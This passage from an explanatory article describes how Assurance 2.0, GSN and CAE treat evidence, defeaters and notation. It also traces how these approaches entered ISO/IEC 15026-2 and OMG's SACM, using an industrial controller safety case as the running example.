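Such figures should be used cautiously. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a review in which Graydon and Holloway found that 12 other proposals for calculating confidence could all produce implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that their own calculation is a simpler special case because it assumes deductive steps. The numbers are probably more useful for finding a case's weak points than for deciding whether to accept it.

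Evidence in Assurance 2.0 also has to discriminate between a claim and its opposite. One measure of this, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

[P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)] / [P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*)],

where P(*e* | *c*) is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. A value near 1 means strong evidence, a value near 0 means weak evidence, and a negative value counts against the claim.

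Suppose the controller's true error rate is 0.001 a year if the claim is true and 0.02 if it is false. An error-free trial of 300 unit-years then has a 74% chance if the claim is true and about a 0.25% chance if it is false, so the measure is 0.99. But if all the controller's errors correct themselves and its log doesn't record such errors, the trial will appear error-free whether or not the claim is true, and the measure is zero. Bloomfield and Rushby generally recommend asking the question informally instead of putting numbers on it.

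Writers must also look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the case. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim, as when the trial sites ran the controller at half its normal load. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a factory's record of five errors in a month. The writer has to refute each defeater, change the system or the case to deal with it, or openly accept it as a remaining risk. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a doubt may lead to new claims or new evidence, or may turn out not to apply.

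Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest asking a separate team to write a "countercase" arguing that the top claim is false. That team needs only one strong defeater to succeed. This directly addresses Haddon-Cave's complaint about writers who start by assuming the system is safe.

GSN moved in the same direction. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) describes new notation for challenging an argument and for linking it to a separate argument about confidence, so a GSN user can record the same doubts. Assurance 2.0 differs by requiring a search for these doubts before the case is finished.

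### Does the notation make arguments better?

GSN is more common than CAE, at least in research. *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024) reviews 51 studies of security cases, of which 27 suggest GSN and nine suggest CAE. But popularity is weak evidence of quality, because people also choose a notation for its tools or training courses, or because their colleagues already use it.

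Kelly wrote in 2003 that GSN had helped companies understand their safety arguments and agree on them faster. He listed users including the Eurofighter's avionics and London's Jubilee line extension, but gave no measurements with the list. The 2021 standard states only that GSN "can improve comprehension" and that using it does not establish the truth of an argument.

None of these writers reports an experiment in which reviewers looked for mistakes in the same argument drawn in GSN and in CAE. The closest evidence is *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), which reports interviews with 19 practitioners, 17 of whom had used structured notations and 13 of whom had used written narratives. Many liked the structured notations because they helped to organise information, but four had complaints, including one who thought the details of the notation distracted people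 from the essential parts of the argument. The interviews show what users think of the notations, but not whether their safety cases contained fewer mistakes.

Hawkins, at York, believes that the existing notations are good enough and that the process of writing a case needs to improve. Hawkins proposes that writers stop after each new level of the argument and look for challenges to it before continuing. This is close to what Bloomfield and Rushby want, although Hawkins uses GSN. Hawkins's view is also plausible for the controller example, where the most serious mistake would be injecting unrepresentative faults. That mistake can go unnoticed in either notation unless somebody asks the right question. CAE Blocks require a side-claim, which makes the question harder to skip. This is a good reason to prefer them to basic CAE or GSN, but nobody in this debate has measured how much the side-claim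 helps.

Users can also switch notations without changing software. Adelard sells a program called ASCE that supports basic CAE, GSN version 3 and "ASCAD 2.0", a newer form of CAE that follows Assurance 2.0. ASCE can check a diagram against the rules of its notation, which can catch a missing link but can't establish whether the injected faults were realistic. Researchers are also trying to automate some checks on content. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) uses logic programming to look for inconsistencies between claims.

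*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies Assurance 2.0, and therefore CAE's elements, to part of a safety case about cyber misuse of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). Under Assurance 2.0, the top claim has no support until the developers have dismissed every potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. But people may discover new threats after a model's release, when there is little time to investigate them all. The paper therefore proposes a way to rank defeaters so that developers can deal with the most significant ones first.

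## How the two approaches entered ISO/IEC 15026 and SACM

Two international standards now accommodate both CAE and GSN. ISO/IEC 15026-2 defines the parts of an assurance case and how they fit together. The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) lets one program open a case created in another. A metamodel formally describes the elements that a kind of model may contain and how they may be linked. Emmet describes SACM as a technical standard for exchanging data when working within ISO 15026.

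### The recursive definition of 2011

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published the first edition of Part 2 in February 2011. IEEE (2011), the engineering institute, adopted it as its own standard later that year. An explanatory figure in the text defines an assurance case as a group of four things,

*a* = (*c*, *j*, *es*, *g*),

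where *c* is a claim, *j* is a justification for choosing that claim, *es* is a set of evidence, and *g* is an argument that the evidence makes the claim true. An item of evidence may be a fact, a piece of data, an object, a claim or another assurance case. The last option makes the definition recursive, because a case can contain smaller cases. Bishop and Bloomfield had used "evidence" in a similarly broad way in 1998.

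For the industrial controller, *c* is the claim that it fails dangerously at most 0.0001 times a year, and *g* is the multiplication. The justification *j* might be that the factory's accident target depends on this rate. The evidence consists of two smaller cases, one for the error rate and one for the share of errors that end safely. In the error-rate case, the evidence is the field trial report and the argument is a statistical calculation. The recursion stops at the report because it is data.

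The recursion also stops at an assumption, which is a claim that serves as evidence without a case of its own. The binding text requires a reason for every assumption, although the explanatory figure shows assumptions without one. Unless an assumption is true by its role in the case, the text also requires the basis for estimating how uncertain it is. If the controller's makers assumed that "test inputs match real use", they would have to explain why they believe it and how they judged the chance of being wrong.

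Nothing in the case may support itself, even indirectly. For example, the makers may not argue both that the error log is complete because the monitor catches every error, and that the monitor catches every error because no error is missing from the log.

Each argument also needs a justification for its method of reasoning. This is close to the side-claim that Adelard's CAE Blocks introduced in 2014.

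Writers may use any notation if they include a mapping from their case to the standard's components. A note allows the mapping to assign a meaning to a missing component, so a case that omits an uncertainty could count as stating that it is zero. This makes it easier to fit existing cases to the standard, but an uncertainty that nobody has estimated is unlikely to be zero.

### Two legs under one argument

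IEEE's text allows only one argument for each claim. The writer may instead attach evidence, assumptions or sub-claims directly to the claim, much as in basic CAE. Either way, the makers cannot draw two argument legs as two arguments for the same top claim. They can get the same effect by adding a layer:

- **Top claim:** the controller has at most 0.0001 dangerous failures a year.
- **Its only argument:** each sub-claim below is enough to establish the top claim.
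- **Sub-claim 1:** the analysis of errors and injected faults correctly limits the rate to 0.0001. Its own argument is the multiplication.
- **Sub-claim 2:** the analysis of 23,000 unit-years of operation correctly limits the rate to 0.0001. Its own argument is the black-box calculation.

The sub-claims have to be about the two analyses. If they only repeated the top claim, the top claim would be supporting itself.

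The top-level argument must also establish how uncertain its conclusion is, which depends on how likely the two legs are to share a flaw. A diagram with two separate arguments has no obvious place for this reasoning. The one-argument rule requires the writer to add an extra layer, which can hold it.

A case could still conform even if its writer assumed independence for no good reason. The standard requires the contents to exist but sets no requirements for their quality, according to the scope in *Systems and software engineering*, the page for the standard from its British publisher, BSI.

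### Valid and sound arguments in the 2022 edition

The second edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), replaces the group of four with a three-field record. The main field holds the top claim and the argument for it, the evidence field holds a set of evidence items, and the report field holds a narrative introduction. Each evidence item has its own scope, uncertainty and assumptions. For the fault-injection report, the scope might be one version of the software, and an assumption might be that injected faults resemble real ones.

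The new edition also restricts a context to definitions, references to documents, and basic assumptions shared by cases throughout a field. The claim that a particular factory's controllers match their design document is none of these, so it belongs in the argument. This restriction would remove the ambiguity in the GSN context box that cites a design document.

The edition defines an assurance case as an artefact that provides "a convincing and sound argument" for a claim. An argument is *valid* if true premises would guarantee a true conclusion. It is *sound* if it is valid and its premises are true.

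The controller's multiplication is a valid argument because the limit of 0.0001 follows from its two premises. If more than 1% of real errors are dangerous, one of those premises is false, so the argument is still valid but not sound.

The step from the field trial to the error rate is harder. Seeing no errors in 300 unit-years does not prove that the rate is at most 0.01, since a worse controller could have had the same result by chance. The makers can repair the argument by weakening its conclusion to one that follows mathematically. If the trial matched real use, a controller with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing it without an error.

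Taken literally, the definition would therefore require the deductive reasoning that Rushby recommends. It would also mean that nobody could be sure a document was an assurance case, because the truth of the premises is what reviewers doubt. The rest of the text is less strict, listing doubt about the validity of an inference as a source of uncertainty and mentioning a "degree of validity", which makes no sense if validity is all or nothing. The second edition, like the first, sets no requirements for the quality of the contents. Since the standard provides no test for soundness, "sound" is best read as an aim for the writer.

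An annex compares the edition's terms with those of GSN, SACM and CAE. Users of GSN or CAE can start from this comparison when they write the mapping that the standard still requires.

### The development of SACM

The Object Management Group (OMG) is a computer industry consortium best known for UML, a notation for designing software. Its work on assurance cases began as two projects. Adelard and the University of York led one, the Argument Metamodel, which brought together the common elements of GSN and CAE. The Ministry of Defence partly funded British participation through a research programme on software systems. The other project produced a metamodel for evidence, which covered details such as document versions. According to Emmet, the commercial reason for the effort was that buyers see less risk in a program that uses an open standard.

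The dates below come from the catalogue page, OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026).

| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | January 2013 | Put the two metamodels in one container |
| 1.1 | June 2015 | Corrected terms and logical faults |
| 2.0 | March 2018 | Integrated arguments and evidence in one design |
| 2.1 | April 2020 | Added a graphical notation for arguments |
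| 2.2 | June 2021 | Explained how to connect packages |
| 2.3 | October 2023 | Added a profile for UML programs |
| 2.4 beta | September 2026 | Restructured the model |

The latest formal version of SACM is 2.3. OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM)* (2020) explains the long gap before version 2.0. The revision group drafted an integrated metamodel at a meeting in Berlin in 2013, but the changes were too large for a minor release, so version 1.1 left the underlying design mostly alone.

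Version 2.3 of OMG's SACM still refers to the 2011 edition of ISO/IEC 15026-2, which the second edition had replaced almost a year earlier.

### The controller in SACM

SACM represents a statement as a Claim and a pointer to a document as an ArtifactReference. It has three main kinds of link. An AssertedInference links claims to the claim they support, an AssertedEvidence links a document to a claim, and an AssertedContext attaches a definition, a limit on scope or a precondition. An ArgumentReasoning element explains why a link holds. "Asserted" means only that the author declares the link to hold, and a reviewer may disagree.

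The controller's argument needs these elements:

| Label | SACM element | Content or link |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Claim | At most 0.0001 dangerous failures a year |
| C2 | Claim | At most 0.01 errors a year |
| C3 | Claim | At least 99% of errors end safely |
| C4 | Claim | Test inputs match real use |
| R1 | ArgumentReasoning | Multiply the error rate by the dangerous fraction |
| I1 | AssertedInference | From C2 and C3 to C1, explained by R1 |
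| A1 | ArtifactReference | Field trial report |
| A2 | ArtifactReference | Fault-injection report |
| E1 | AssertedEvidence | From A1 to C2 |
| E2 | AssertedEvidence | From A2 to C3 |
| X1 | AssertedContext | From C4 to E1 |
| X2 | AssertedContext | From C4 to E2 |

Every claim also has one of six declaration states:

- *Asserted*, the default, means that the author puts the claim forward and should support it.
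- *NeedsSupport* means that the support is still missing.
- *Assumed* means that the author deliberately offers no support. C4 has this state.
- *Axiomatic* means that the claim is true by its nature and needs no support.
- *Defeated* means that counter-evidence or a counter-argument has overturned the claim.
- *AsCited* means that the claim takes its state from another claim that it cites.

Links have states too. If the makers have not yet shown that the trial sites were typical, they can mark E1 as needing support and leave C2 unchanged. A reviewer can then see that the doubt is about the connection between the report and the claim.

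To mark counter-evidence, the author sets the isCounter flag on a link. Suppose a factory's log records five errors in a month. The makers would add the log as a document, link it to C2 with the flag on, and mark C2 as defeated. Version 2.1 doesn't then require them to change the top claim, C1, because OMG leaves the evaluation of arguments outside the standard. C1 could therefore still appear supported even though its sub-claim C2 is defeated.

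OMG's draft edit for SACM 2.4 addresses this by requiring a supporting claim to be undefeated for the claim above it to be undefeated. This works for C2 and C3, since the multiplication depends on both, but it would be wrong for argument legs. In version 2.1, the makers can draw each leg as its own inference to C1, and each inference is an assertion that its sources are sufficient. Under the proposed rule, defeating one leg would also defeat C1, even if the other leg were intact. The draft also adds "joins" for combining links, which might provide a way to mark the legs as alternatives.

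A more basic problem was that version 2.0 of OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM)* (2018) contradicted itself on the direction of an inference. Clause 11.13 has the source support the target, and clause 11.14 reverses this. A program that followed clause 11.14 would read I1 backwards, taking the limit of 0.0001 as support for the claims about errors and injected faults. The two clauses agree in versions 2.1 and 2.3, where the source supports the target.

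### Translating GSN and CAE

Through version 2.3, SACM's annex on other notations contained only two web addresses, one for the GSN community's mapping and one for Adelard's mapping of CAE. OMG's *Mappings from existing industrial notations for assurance cases*, a draft annex for version 2.4, spells out both mappings.

A GSN assumption becomes a claim in the assumed state. A GSN context becomes a document rather than a claim, which favours the view that a context box only defines the subject. A GSN away goal, which uses a claim from another module, becomes a citation.

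The draft's treatment of GSN's justifications as axiomatic is questionable. If the makers write that they chose particular faults to inject because those are the most common in the field, a reviewer has good reason to ask for data, but the translated file would mark the statement as needing none.

CAE has fewer elements than GSN to translate into SACM. Claims stay claims, evidence becomes documents, and the argument node becomes an ArgumentReasoning element, which can also join several links. The mapping has no separate element for side-claims, so a program could store one as an ordinary sub-claim but would lose its special role. In its draft summary of SACM 2.4, OMG nevertheless promises support for every concept in GSN, CAE and Assurance 2.0.

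The draft annex also recommends writing cases directly in SACM, with GSN as an optional notation on top.

### Adelard's part in the two standards

Adelard's role in SACM is well documented. The copyright notices in versions 2.0 and 2.1 name both Adelard and York, with dates from 2010. OMG lists Adelard among the five companies that submitted the specification and York among the three organisations that supported it. The list of contributors to the 2.4 beta still includes York but not Adelard.

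GSN seems to have had more influence on SACM's later design. The goals for revising version 1.0 included better support for GSN and ISO/IEC 15026-2, but not for CAE. That may not reflect a preference for GSN, since CAE has so few elements that version 1.0 may have handled them already. SACM also influenced GSN. According to *RAAML-34* (2021), an entry in OMG's issue tracker, the GSN standard has defined its elements as extensions of SACM's since its second version.

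The evidence for ISO/IEC 15026-2 is only indirect. Both editions credit a joint technical committee and name no individual authors. The bibliography in IEEE's text lists Tim Kelly's thesis on GSN but nothing under Adelard's name. It also lists the 1997 guidance to Defence Standard 00-55, the military software standard for which Adelard drafted the safety case requirement. Adelard's ideas could have reached the committee through that guidance, but the citation doesn't show that anyone from Adelard worked on the text. The standard's phrase "convincing and sound argument" also resembles the manual's "convincing and valid argument", but this is even weaker evidence.

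### Use of SACM so far

Emmet named Adelard's own ASCE and a GSN tool from NASA as two programs that supported version 1.0. Adoption was slow enough that *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* said in 2019 that nobody had sufficiently explained how to use SACM. The paper came out of work on the specification and provided metamodels to help users of existing notations convert their cases. York also produced Selviandro's doctoral thesis on designing a notation from a metamodel, *Metamodel-Driven Development of an Assurance Case Notation* (2021), which Richard Hawkins co-supervised. Most of this activity involves people or institutions that helped write the standard, so it is weak evidence of demand from industry.

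Even OMG did not use SACM consistently. Its risk analysis language, RAAML, defined its own GSN elements instead of building on SACM. Robert Martin of MITRE, an American research organisation, reported the mismatch in April 2021, and OMG deferred resolving it.

Martin has also reported faults in SACM. According to one entry in the open issues for OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*, "defeated" and "asCited" do not belong in the same list as the other states. In the controller example, if somebody refutes C4, the assumption that test inputs match real use, the makers must change its state from "assumed" to "defeated", and the file no longer records that it was an assumption.

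David A. Wheeler of the Linux Foundation complained in 2020 that SACM doesn't record the positions or sizes of the boxes in a diagram, although people often arrange a diagram carefully to make it easier to understand. The omission affects SACM's main purpose, which is to let different programs exchange assurance cases. The closed issues for the *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* show that OMG ruled layout information out of scope for version 2.3. If the controller's makers send their case to a customer who uses a different program, the claims and links should all arrive, but the program or the customer will have to lay out the diagram again.
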